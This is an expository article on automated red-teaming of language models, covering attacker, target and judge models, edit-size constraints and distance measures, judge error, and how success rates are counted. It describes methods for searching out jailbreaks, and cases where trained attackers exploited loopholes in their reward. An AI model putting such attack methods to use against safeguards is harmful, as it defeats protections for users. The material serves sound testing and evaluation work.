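# Automated generation of adversarial prompts against language models: the choice of attacker model and the control of edit size

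## Finding a nearby prompt that makes a model fail

Red-teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it misbehave, so that its developers find failures before its users do. In automated red-teaming, a program runs the search, and a second language model usually writes the inputs. One form starts from an existing prompt and looks for a small edit that turns an acceptable reply into an unacceptable one. How well this works depends on what kind of model makes the edits and how large an edit the tester allows.

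### Seed prompt, attacker, target and judge

Suppose a kitchenware shop puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it never to name a rival brand. The chatbot is the target, the model under test. A tester starts with a question that a customer might ask, such as "Which of your kettles boils fastest?" This is the seed prompt. The attacker, which may be a model or a simpler procedure, rewords the question and sends the result to the chatbot. The judge then checks whether the reply names a rival. If it does, the tester has found a failure; otherwise, the attacker can try again. If the attacker is a trainable model, it can also be trained on the judge's score.

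NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the same arrangement in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It notes that the loop needs only query access to each model and that no human has to refine the candidate prompts.

The judge can be very simple. For the shop, a few lines of code that look for brand names on a list might do, and Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, mention a similar function that checks replies for social security numbers. But judges make mistakes. If one rival trades under the name Heron, the list will flag a harmless reply about a heron-shaped teapot and miss a reply that recommends "the firm with the blue bird on the box". Perez and colleagues consider misses worse than false alarms, since people or a second classifier can check the false alarms afterwards, while a missed failure stays hidden. Casper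 and colleagues, in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), object to using an off-the-shelf classifier at all. They want testers to look at what the target produces in its intended setting, then choose labels that fit, and then build the judge. Building the judge carefully matters more once the attacker trains on its score, because the training will push the attacker towards prompts whose replies the judge wrongly flags as failures.

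### What the attacker can see

An attacker with black-box access can send prompts to the target and read its replies, as a customer of the shop can, but has no access to its weights, gradients or internal states. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use only a system's normal interfaces. Some services also return the probabilities of the words in a reply, or several alternative replies, and each of these gives the attacker more information.

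An attacker with white-box access knows the whole system, including the weights. It can therefore compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the target's output, and use them to look for promising edits without trying each one. This is a strong assumption, and NIST says the main reason for making it is that developers want to know how a system holds up against a worst-case adversary. Gray-box settings fall between white-box and black-box ones. For instance, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights.

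In a transfer attack, the attacker finds a prompt that succeeds on a substitute model, without querying the target, and then tries it on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, uses this strict definition and gives the attacker full access to the substitute. NIST also counts methods that first query the target to train the substitute. In the shop's case, a tester could give an openly available chatbot the same rule about rivals, find a question that makes it break the rule, and put that question to the shop's own assistant. Because the attacker gets no feedback from the target while developing the prompt, a low success rate may mean only that the two models fail on different prompts.

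### From human testers to language models

People did this work before it was automated. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook AI Research (2019) asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers found offensive but a classifier passed as safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on those messages and asked the workers to beat the new version, for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. The target was a detector of offensive language, not a chatbot, but the process is similar. The workers adapted to the classifier by using less profanity and more negation. In hand-labelled samples of 100 messages, 13% of those written with no model to beat contained profanity and 12% contained negation, compared with 0% and 23% of those written to beat the classifier.

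*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known human effort to attack chatbots. Researchers at Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers try to make AI assistants behave badly in open-ended conversations, which produced 38,961 attacks. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attempt from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 workers, so the collection reflects the habits of a fairly small group.

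Critics of using people to find adversarial prompts usually say that it is expensive and slow, and that reading toxic text all day is a strain. The difficulty of scaling is a stronger objection than the strain, which is less certain. When Ganguli and colleagues surveyed their workers, they reported enjoying the task and having no significant negative emotions.

Some months earlier, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had replaced the human writer with a language model. They used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, as both the target chatbot and the attacker, with a different prompt for each role. A smaller classifier detected offensive replies. When they asked the attacker for questions to put to someone, half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies (3.7%). They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's output as the reward, and the rate rose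 above 40% in the most aggressive setting.

In the same setting, the attacker's questions became repetitive, and 78% of them contained one particular word, because training had reinforced a pattern that worked. Perez and colleagues had anticipated this risk and added a penalty for drifting too far from the attacker's original distribution over text. With a heavier penalty, the questions were more varied but exposed fewer failures. The penalty keeps the questions fluent and somewhat varied, but it does not keep them on a given topic, let alone close to a given customer's question.

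In *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025) gave the attacker a dataset of seed prompts and required every altered prompt to stay close to its seed. Some of the seeds came from conversations that Ganguli's crowdworkers had written.

### The search problem

Nöther and colleagues state the task as an optimisation with a constraint:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\,R\big(P,\, M(T_{\theta}(P))\big)\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad dist\big(P,\, T_{\theta}(P)\big) \le \epsilon \;\text{ for all } P \in \mathcal{P}$$

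The symbols stand for the following:

- $P$ is a seed prompt, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the dataset from which the seed prompts come: for the shop, perhaps 200 questions from its customers.
- $T_\theta$ is the attacker. It takes a seed prompt and returns an altered one, $T_\theta(P)$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the attacker's adjustable parameters.
- $M$ is the target, so $M(T_\theta(P))$ is the target's reply to the altered prompt.
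- $R$ is the judge's score, which is higher the worse the reply.
- $\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{P}}$ is the expected value, here the average over seed prompts.
- $dist$ measures how far the altered prompt lies from its seed, and $\epsilon$ is the budget, the largest distance allowed.

If the shop's judge scores 1 for a reply that names a rival and 0 otherwise, and the attacker finds a failing version of 30 of the 200 questions within the budget, the quantity to maximise is 30/200, or 0.15.

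The maximum runs over $\theta$, so the aim is to find a single attacker that does well across the whole dataset. Searching separately for each seed would be a different problem and take more computation. The constraint applies to each seed separately, so an attacker cannot exceed the distance limit on one question by making a smaller edit to another. The objective does not average over the target's possible replies, because Nöther and colleagues made their targets always choose the most probable next word, so the same prompt always gives the same reply. For a chatbot that samples its words, a tester would also have to average over repeated replies.

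The idea of a bounded change comes from work on image classifiers. According to NIST, Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier assign it to a chosen wrong class. The objective above instead limits the size of the change and maximises the outcome within that limit.

This is harder with text than with images, because pixels can shift by tiny amounts while words can only be swapped, added or dropped. Dinan and colleagues point out that even a small edit to a sentence can greatly change its meaning. "Which kettles do you sell?" and "Which kettles don't you sell?" differ by three characters, but the second practically invites the model to name a rival. Nöther and colleagues leave $dist$ open in their general statement, so whether such a pair counts as close depends on the measure chosen.

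### Why stay close to the seed

If $\epsilon$ is zero, the attacker can't change anything, and the search becomes an ordinary test on a fixed list of questions. A very large $\epsilon$ effectively removes the constraint, so the attacker may send any prompt that works. An intermediate value is preferable to either extreme.

A fixed list of prompts is too narrow a test. Nöther and colleagues observe that changing the word order or adding a few characters can considerably change how harmful the reply is, so a target that responds safely to the listed wording may fail when a customer rephrases the question. Searching around each seed prompt gives the tester a result close to the worst case among similar prompts.

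Free search shows where a target is easiest to break and may show little else. The attacker that found one successful word and kept using it did what it was rewarded for. A shop that ran it might collect thousands of failures about one odd subject and still not know whether the target handles questions about kettles or returns safely. When every altered prompt belongs to a seed, each failure has a known topic and writing style. The tester can then count failures by topic and see where the attacker kept failing, which an open-ended search does not record systematically.

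Many automated jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to drop its restrictions) append a long string of seemingly random characters to a request that the target would otherwise refuse. Ordinary users would hardly ever type such a string by accident. Perez and colleagues had already insisted on well-formed natural language because they wanted to find failures that users might encounter. Nöther and colleagues argue that staying close to a realistic seed prompt serves the same purpose, and also lets the search start from harmless questions as well as forbidden requests.

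This last argument is plausible but only partly supported. Their experiments measure how toxic the replies are and how similar the prompts remain, but not how often real people write such prompts. They also concede that most of the prompts they found contain small errors, such as typing mistakes, bad grammar or unrelated words. Customers often make typing mistakes, but unrelated words make a prompt look less like something a customer would write.

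The constraint also makes a poor result harder to interpret. Nöther and colleagues think it very unlikely that every seed has a harmful version close by, so the best achievable success rate is unknown. If an attacker fails on 170 of the shop's 200 questions, the chatbot may be robust around those questions or the attacker may be weak, and one attacker's score isn't enough to tell which. Comparing several attackers on the same seeds and budget helps, because if any of them finds a harmful version near a seed, the others missed one that existed.

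### Rewriting a sentence and revising it

Most attackers so far have been autoregressive models, the usual kind of language model, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from left to right. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, write the probability that such a model gives to a text of $L$ tokens as

$$p(x) = p(x^1)\prod_{i=2}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})$$

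where $x^i$ is the token in position $i$. Each token depends only on those before it. To change "fastest" to "quietest" in the question about kettles, the model must produce the entire question again and copy every other word correctly on the way. Suppose, to take invented figures, that it copies each token faithfully with probability 0.98. Over 20 tokens the chance of a perfect copy is 0.98 to the twentieth power, about 0.67, so a third of the rewrites would contain a change that nobody asked for. Nöther and colleagues add that this way of writing offers no natural dial for how much the model may alter.

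A diffusion language model predicts tokens at many positions at once. In the common masked version, training hides a random share of the tokens in a text and the model learns to fill them in. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden, predicts them all together, keeps some of the predictions, hides the rest again and repeats. To edit a question, one could hide only the word "fastest" and let the model fill the gap using the words on both sides, leaving the rest of the question unchanged.

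Diffusion models and autoregressive models differ in how they edit text, but the difference is easy to overstate. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola et al., 2026) explains that plain masked diffusion never revisits a token once it has kept it. To correct earlier choices, the model needs either an extra step that hides some of the kept tokens again or training in which the noise consists of random words instead of blanks. Filling gaps also leaves the number of tokens unchanged, which is awkward when a natural edit would add a word. Newer models have begun to lift that limit, including one presented in *Beyond Replacement* (2026) that learns to insert and delete tokens as well as predict them. Researchers have also taught autoregressive models to insert words or regenerate a single span, though *Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion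 Models* (2026) describes such editing as indirect and often inefficient, because revision usually means generating the whole sequence again.

Nöther and colleagues based their attacker, DART, only loosely on diffusion. DART shifts the seed prompt's embedding, a vector that represents the whole text, in a single step. A separate program then writes a sentence to match the shifted vector.

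## How edit size and attack success are measured

A tester who wants to keep altered prompts close to their seeds needs to measure how different two texts are. In a shorter form of the shop's question, "Which kettle boils fastest?", changing the last word to "quickest" preserves the meaning, while changing it to "slowest" reverses it. Yet counting changed words gives both edits the same score, and counting changed characters makes the reversal the smaller edit.

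### Counting characters and words

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Write $D(i,j)$ for the distance between the first $i$ characters of string $a$ and the first $j$ characters of string $b$. Then $D(i,0)=i$, $D(0,j)=j$, and

$$D(i,j)=\min\big\{D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\big\}$$

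where the square bracket equals 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. The terms stand for deleting a character, inserting one, and substituting or keeping one. "Fastest" and "quickest" share the ending "est", so only "fast" has to become "quick", which takes four substitutions and an insertion. Turning "fast" into "slow" takes four substitutions. Kim, Na and Choi (2025), in *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, convert the distance into a similarity that allows for length, $1 - D/\max(|a|,|b|)$, where $D$ is the distance between the full strings and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are their lengths.

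Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length $n$ differ:

$$d_H(a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}[a_i\neq b_i]$$

Hamming distance allows only substitutions. "Slowest" differs from "fastest" in four characters, but "quickest" is one letter longer, so using it gives the two questions different lengths and leaves the distance undefined. If the tester pads the shorter question with a blank at the end, every character after the changed word is off by one position and the count rises to 9. Hamming distance suits an attacker that replaces tokens in fixed positions, as a masked diffusion model does when it fills gaps, but works badly for one that adds or drops words.

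Jaccard overlap compares the sets of words $A$ and $B$ that occur in the two texts:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Each edited kettle question and the seed share three words out of five different words in total, so their overlap is 0.6. The formula ignores word order, so "Does the lid fit the kettle?" and "Does the kettle fit the lid?" have an overlap of 1. Overlap also depends heavily on prompt length. Replacing one word in a prompt of 40 different words lowers the overlap only to 39/41, or 0.95, so a fixed threshold lets an attacker replace many more words in a long prompt than in a short one.

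The simplest measure is the change in word count, $\Delta w = w(P') - w(P)$, where $w$ is the number of words, $P$ the seed and $P'$ the altered prompt. Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, used it to compare two attackers that rewrite prompts. Against GPT-3.5, successful prompts were on average 2.5 words longer than the original questions with Takemoto's own method and 20.1 words longer with PAIR, an earlier method. Takemoto was concerned that unusual length might give an attack away, and $\Delta w$ is a reasonable measure of unusual length. It is a very poor measure of closeness, since "Where is my refund?" has as many words as the kettle question.

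| Measure | "fastest" → "quickest" | "fastest" → "slowest" |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance, in characters | 5 | 4 |
| Levenshtein similarity | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Hamming distance, in words | 1 | 1 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Change in word count | 0 | 0 |

A small Levenshtein distance still tells the tester something, namely that a user could produce the altered prompt by a slip of the finger.

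### Embedding similarity

Counting characters and words can also make a harmless paraphrase look distant. "What's your speediest kettle?" has only one word in common with the seed, an overlap of 1/7, though a customer would mean much the same by it. For this reason researchers often compare embeddings instead. If $u$ and $v$ are the embeddings of two texts, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

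which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, turn this into a distance, $1-\cos(u,v)$, and treat a prompt as close to its seed if the distance stays below a chosen limit. The value depends on the model that computes the embeddings, so 0.7 in one study need not mean the same as 0.7 in another.

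Cosine similarity mostly reflects what a text is about. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces this to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation, and calls the result "negation blindness". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example. Two long sentences about research grants, identical except for an added "very well" in one, had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. This is a single pair, and one extra word may shift the embedding of a long sentence less than that of a four-word question.

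Opposites cause a similar difficulty because embedding models learn from the contexts in which words occur, and "hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a paper on Turkish synonyms, reviews earlier work in which such pairs appeared as similar as true synonyms, and notes that the problem persists in newer embeddings. "Fastest" and "slowest" are also opposites, so the shop could not rely on a high cosine similarity to show that the question still asks for a fast kettle.

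The embedding may still contain the missing information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines text encoders used to match captions with images. Adding "not" to a concept moved its embedding by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction. The paper concludes that the encoder represents negation and that the failure lies in how systems use the embedding. This is plausible because two vectors of the same length that differ by 31% of it have a cosine similarity of $1-0.31^2/2$, or about 0.95. A clear shift in the embedding therefore lowers the score by only about 0.05, and an ordinary change of wording could lower it as much.

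Training an attacker under a limit on cosine similarity can reward it for finding prompts that are close in the embedding space but quite different in meaning. Addepalli and colleagues warn that an adversary could craft such prompts, so they kept the embedding model out of prompt generation and used it only to measure the results.

Different measures can also disagree about the same texts. Kim and colleagues had a model work new requests into existing prompts and then compared the results with the originals. In the final version of their procedure, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.88, the Levenshtein similarity 0.76 and the cosine similarity of the embeddings 0.57. The average prompt would pass a minimum of 0.7 on either surface measure but fail it on the embedding measure, so an edit budget means little unless the tester names the measure. The last refinement to the procedure raised the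 embedding similarity from 0.55 to 0.57 but lowered the Levenshtein similarity from 0.77 to 0.76.

### Perplexity

Perplexity often appears alongside these measures, but it is a property of one text and involves no comparison with the seed. For a text of $L$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x^i\mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent text scores low and gibberish scores high, which is why some defences use perplexity as a filter.

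A low perplexity score doesn't show that a prompt is close to the seed. "What time do you open on Sunday?" is fluent but has nothing to do with kettles, while "Wich kettel boils fastest?" is three character edits from the seed and would probably score worse. This matters particularly for diffusion-based attackers. Lüdke and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, found that their attacker's prompts had about the same perplexity as ordinary user prompts. That is good evidence that the prompts resemble normal text, but not that they resemble the requests the researchers started with. Perplexity is also averaged over tokens, so a single bizarre word in a long prompt may barely affect the score.

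### Whether the prompt still asks the same thing

Some researchers check separately whether an edited prompt keeps its meaning, because a small edit can reverse a question and a large one can preserve it. Intent retention is the share of successful attacks that still concern what the seed prompt asked about. To estimate it, Nöther and colleagues aimed to collect 100 exchanges per method that their judge had classed as toxic, and checked by hand whether the target model's reply was related to the seed prompt.

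"Related" is a generous standard. If the shop's chatbot answers the question about the slowest kettle by naming a rival's model, an annotator could fairly count the intent as retained because the reply is still about how fast kettles boil. An annotator who asks whether the customer's question was preserved would say no. Both readings are defensible, and a tester has to choose between them before annotation starts because the choice can't be made with a distance formula.

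Intent retention can also rest on very few cases, because it covers only successful attacks. FLIRT, one of the methods that Nöther and colleagues tested, had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 on harmless seed prompts and an intent retention of 0%. But it succeeded on only 0.12% of those prompts, so the zero probably reflects a handful of exchanges. The similarity appears to be an average over all the altered prompts, nearly all of which failed. The two figures are therefore weak evidence that prompts can be similar without sharing a meaning.

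A second model can do the checking at larger scale. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o each rewritten prompt and a list of 22 requests, and asked which request the prompt contained. It chose correctly 86.59% of the time, compared with about 4.5% for guessing. Their test shows that the request remains recognisable among rather different alternatives. The test would not catch a switch from "fastest" to "slowest" unless both questions were on the list.

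Takemoto's judge receives the original question and the reply to the rewritten one, and in most of the experiments it decides whether the reply directly answers the original. A prompt that has drifted to another subject should therefore fail. Addepalli and colleagues instead give their judge the altered question and the reply. Success alone doesn't show that the altered question kept the original intent, so they examine relevance separately. Two studies could report the same success rate even though one counts prompts that the other would discard.

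### What counts as a failure

The judge's standard differs even more from study to study. Nöther and colleagues count a reply as a success if a classifier gives it a probability above 50% of being toxic. Such a classifier looks for offensive language, which only partly overlaps with harm. In one of their printed examples for DART, the seed asks for the swear words that the comedian George Carlin thought could not be said on television, and the reply lists them. The reply is toxic by this standard, although many people would call it a correct answer. The classifier could also miss advice that is dangerous but politely worded.

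Lüdke and colleagues use the StrongREJECT judge, a model trained to score the harmfulness of a reply from 0 to 1, and count scores above 0.5. Panfilov and colleagues, who study how an attacker's general ability affects its success, use the judge from another benchmark, HarmBench. The number of attempts varies as well:

| Study | Judge's criterion | Attempts per seed |
|---|---|---|
| Nöther and colleagues | Toxicity classifier above 50% | One altered prompt |
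| Lüdke and colleagues | StrongREJECT score above 0.5 | Worst reply of up to 2,000 |
| Panfilov and colleagues | HarmBench judge | Best of 25 |
| Takemoto | GPT-3.5 finds a direct answer to the original question | Up to 25 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini labels the reply unsafe | At least 1, 10 or 100 successes in 1,000 questions |

"Worst of 2,000" and "best of 25" describe the same rule from the target's side and the attacker's side: one success is enough.

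Lüdke and colleagues also measured how much the choice of judge affects the success rate. Against a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers had hardened with a training method called MixAT, their attack succeeded on 88% of the harmful requests as measured by StrongREJECT and 45% as measured by the HarmBench judge. The size and direction of the change varied across models and attacks. Against another hardened version, Circuit Breakers, the same switch lowered their attack's success rate from 100% to 91% and raised that of a rival attack, which makes random changes to characters, from 77% to 85%. The gap between the two attacks shrank from 23 points to 6.

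Their attack stayed ahead throughout, and it also had the highest average success rate when they varied the StrongREJECT threshold across its full range. The ranking in their study therefore seems reliable, although the size of the lead depends on the judge. But *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), which reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and ran eight evaluators on identical replies, found that the choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model appeared more robust. Many of the reviewed papers took their criteria from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt without stating what those criteria were.

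### One success in many attempts

Suppose each attempt has the same independent chance $\alpha$ of succeeding. Lüdke and colleagues give the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts as

$$1-(1-\alpha)^N$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, an attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 2.5% with 25 and 86% with 2,000, although the attacker and target are the same in all three cases. Real seeds differ in difficulty, so actual success rates will rise less smoothly, but a rate for one attempt still isn't comparable to a rate for thousands.

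Repeating a prompt can raise attack success even when nobody edits it. Takemoto put 390 forbidden questions to GPT-3.5 up to 25 times each, unaltered, and the model answered 34.4% of them at least once. Addepalli and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, another older model, on the 100 requests in the JailbreakBench collection. The attack success rate was 35% when they asked once and the model always chose the most probable next word, and 70% when they asked 100 times with some randomness. For GPT-4o, the rate rose only from 0% to 3%. They changed the randomness and the number of attempts together, so the increases can't be attributed to repetition alone. To measure what the edits contribute, a tester has to give the unaltered seed prompt as many attempts as the altered prompts.

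Requiring more than one success per seed can reverse a comparison between methods. For each seed, Addepalli and colleagues generated 1,000 questions with their method, ReG-QA, and 1,000 plain paraphrases. Against Mistral 7B, ReG-QA succeeded on 97% of seeds and paraphrasing on 91% when one successful question was enough. When at least 100 of the 1,000 questions had to succeed, paraphrasing led by 75% to 40%. A method that finds only rare weaknesses can therefore score well under the first rule and poorly under the second.

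Small sets of seeds also add uncertainty, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier statistical work. Addepalli and colleagues compare their 82% success rate against GPT-4 with 78% for a leading attack, a difference of four requests on JailbreakBench. With 100 seeds, the usual 95% interval around a rate of 80% extends about eight points either way, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer one attack to the other.

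### When the judge is wrong

If the true success rate is $s$, the rate that the judge reports is on average

$$\mathrm{TPR}\times s+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-s)$$

Here TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech, compared one judge with human labels on 500 replies and found 90.8% agreement. The judge missed 3 of the 186 replies that people labeled unsafe and flagged 43 of the 314 that they labeled safe, so the measured share of unsafe replies was 45.2% instead of the 37.2% found by people. With the same error rates, the measured share would be nearly 14% for a target that never failed.

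False positives do much more damage when an attack makes many attempts. If this judge's errors were independent, it would mark at least one of 25 harmless replies as a success about 97% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a judge that wrongly flags one reply on a sensitive topic will tend to flag others on the same topic, but it is unclear how much lower. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that attacks which generate many candidates can accumulate false positives in this way and says that earlier evaluations had not examined the problem.

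Evidence on how well judges agree is mixed. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the success rates that two recent judges gave for the same two target models differed by about 30%, and an older judge, LlamaGuard, marked many harmless answers as unsafe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found much closer agreement. People labelled 136 of 300 replies unsafe, and GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe. On a larger set of about 3,150 replies, the shares that GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled unsafe differed by about two percentage points. Similar totals can hide disagreement over individual replies, since a false alarm and a miss cancel out. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss all model-based judges. The two papers used different targets, languages and kinds of harm, and a judge's accuracy may vary from one collection to another.

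If the judge's bias were constant across targets, it would not change their order, but a bias that varies can make equally vulnerable targets look different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two targets have the same true success rate, but the judge makes different errors on each, so the expected reported rates are 0.6 and 0.46. This could happen even if the judge's overall accuracy were the same on both targets, because the balance between misses and false alarms could still differ.

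The paper gives the same warning about comparing attacks on a single target. An attacker that writes fluent questions and one that produces garbled text may draw different kinds of replies, and the judge may be less accurate on one kind. A tester comparing them should therefore have people label a sample of replies from each attacker, including replies the judge marked safe.

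## Attackers that write the prompt one token at a time

An autoregressive attacker reads the shop's question and writes a new version from left to right. A tester can ask it for a rewrite, train it on the judge's score, or show it the target's reply and let it try again. None of these methods keeps the new question close to the old one, so researchers limit the changes with an instruction, a penalty, a filter, or a final step that undoes unnecessary edits.

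### Asking for a rewrite

The attacker that takes the least work to set up is a language model given an instruction and no further training. Nöther and colleagues tested three versions, all built on a variant of Llama 2 7B that does not refuse requests. In the zero-shot version, the model receives only the instruction and the seed prompt. In the few-shot version, it also receives three earlier rewrites that succeeded, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to its seed.

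The third version, FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-Context Red Teaming), updates the list of examples as it runs. A new rewrite replaces the lowest-scoring example if it gets a higher score from the judge and its similarity to its own seed is at least 0.75. For the shop, a list that began with three mediocre questions would gradually fill with questions that come closer to making the chatbot name a rival, and the attacker would imitate those.

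Showing the model examples of close rewrites evidently did not make its own rewrites close. The zero-shot rewrites had an average similarity of about 0.7 to their seeds. With fixed examples, the average fell to between 0.38 and 0.53, depending on the target and the dataset, even though every example met the minimum similarity of 0.75. FLIRT's averages ranged from 0.30 to 0.68.

The set-up may explain part of this. Nöther and colleagues describe telling the model to make small modifications, but the instruction printed in their appendix is only a request for a rewrite, with no limit on the changes. The minimum similarity of 0.75 applies only to the examples. They wouldn't add a rewrite with a similarity of 0.3 to the examples, but they would still send it to the target and count it in the results.

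Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, were more specific about size. They ask a model to alter a sentence so that the same model will then misclassify it, for instance by reading a bad film review as a good one. Some of their instructions cap the number of words or letters that may change, while others ask for a paraphrase. A program then checks the result:

$$g(P,P')=\begin{cases}P' & \text{if } h_{\text{word}}(P,P')\le\tau_1 \text{ and } h_{\text{sim}}(P,P')\ge\tau_2\\ P & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

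Here $P$ is the seed, $P'$ is the rewrite, and $h_{\text{word}}$ is the share of words changed. $h_{\text{sim}}$ is BERTScore, a similarity measure that compares the embeddings of individual tokens. If the rewrite fails either test, the program sends the seed unaltered. If $\tau_1$ were 0.15, the attacker could change three words of a 20-word question but none of the four words in "Which kettle boils fastest?"

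An ordinary autoregressive model can make very small edits. In one printed example, GPT-3.5 replaced only the word "just" with "simply" in a negative film review and then classified the review as positive. On a collection of such reviews, the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 was 75%, compared with 33% for an older set of adversarial sentences. This gap overstates the value of the method, because other researchers had written the older sentences to fool different models.

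### Training the attacker on the judge's score

Nöther and colleagues also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, much as Perez and colleagues had done, but with a condition on similarity. They started from T5-base, a small model with about 220 million parameters, in a version that another developer had already trained to paraphrase. The reward is

$$R'(P,P',O')=\begin{cases}-10 & \text{if } \cos(P,P')<\alpha\\ R(P',O') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

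where $O'$ is the target's reply, $\alpha$ is the lowest similarity allowed, and $R$ is the toxicity classifier's logit. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so 0 corresponds to a probability of 50% and −8.6 to about 0.02%.

This reward changes abruptly at $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$, rewrites with similarities of 0.49 and 0.05 both earn −10, so the attacker can't learn from its score that the first was nearly acceptable. Above $\alpha$, greater similarity earns no extra reward, so the attacker has no incentive to make a smaller edit than the budget permits. Breaking the limit scores only a point or two lower than getting a harmless reply, since replies to unaltered seeds averaged between about −8.2 and −9.3. The penalty still prevents a prompt too far from the seed from earning a high reward.

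On average, the attacker mostly stayed within its budget. The mean similarity was 0.89 or 0.90 with $\alpha=0.9$, and between 0.53 and 0.69 with $\alpha=0.5$. But the search problem sets the minimum similarity for each seed separately. A mean of 0.90 with a minimum of 0.9 suggests that many prompts fell slightly short, since a few at 0.95 would offset others at 0.85.

To test whether the penalty was necessary, Nöther and colleagues retrained the attacker without it. Similarity fell to 0.15, against a budget of 0.5, while the mean reward barely changed, from −8.63 to −8.60. Across five training runs of the penalised attacker with different random seeds, the standard error was 0.16 for reward and 0.01 for similarity. Removing the penalty therefore had a clear effect on similarity but no detectable effect on reward.

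The version without the similarity penalty kept one restraint, a drift term of the kind that Perez and colleagues had used. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, write this term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as

$$D_{KL}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(P'\mid P)-\log\rho(P'\mid P)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the attacker in training and $\rho$ is the paraphraser it started from. The formula compares two models' habits and never compares $P'$ with $P$. If the original paraphraser turned the question about the fastest kettle into "Do you sell kettles?" once in a hundred tries, and the trained attacker does so equally often, that rewrite adds nothing to the penalty, however much of the question it has lost. The ablation is good evidence that a limit on drift cannot stand in for a limit on edit size.

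Nöther and colleagues draw a further conclusion, that the similarity penalty does not reduce the quality of the attacks. Their numbers also allow a less flattering reading. A mean reward of −8.60 lies within the range that unaltered seeds scored, so the attacker appears to have learned almost nothing about provoking toxic replies even when it could write whatever it liked. Perez and colleagues, with a far larger attacker and no seed to stay near, had exceeded 40% success. If an attacker fails without the constraint, its failure under the constraint says little about whether autoregressive models can make effective small edits. (Nöther and colleagues don't name the target for this comparison, which makes it harder to interpret.)

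Roth and colleagues had more success with a T5 paraphraser, on an easier task. Their targets were sentiment classifiers for film reviews and financial news. The reward is

$$r(P,P')=\max\big(0,\;\min(a,\;\eta\,\delta(P,P')\,V(P,P'))\big)$$

where $V$ is the fall in the target's confidence in the correct label, $\eta$ scales it, $a$ caps it, and $\delta$ is 1 if the rewrite passes every constraint and 0 if it fails any. The constraints include a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, a length within 30 characters of the original, and a test by another model that the rewrite does not contradict the original. That last test can catch reversals of meaning that cosine similarity misses.

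They added some of these rules after watching the attacker, each to close a loophole it had found. It had learned to write very short sentences, and to soften a review by putting a word such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the beginning or end, whatever the review was about. A tester at the shop should read a sample of the prompts during training, since a list of rules written in advance will probably miss some loopholes.

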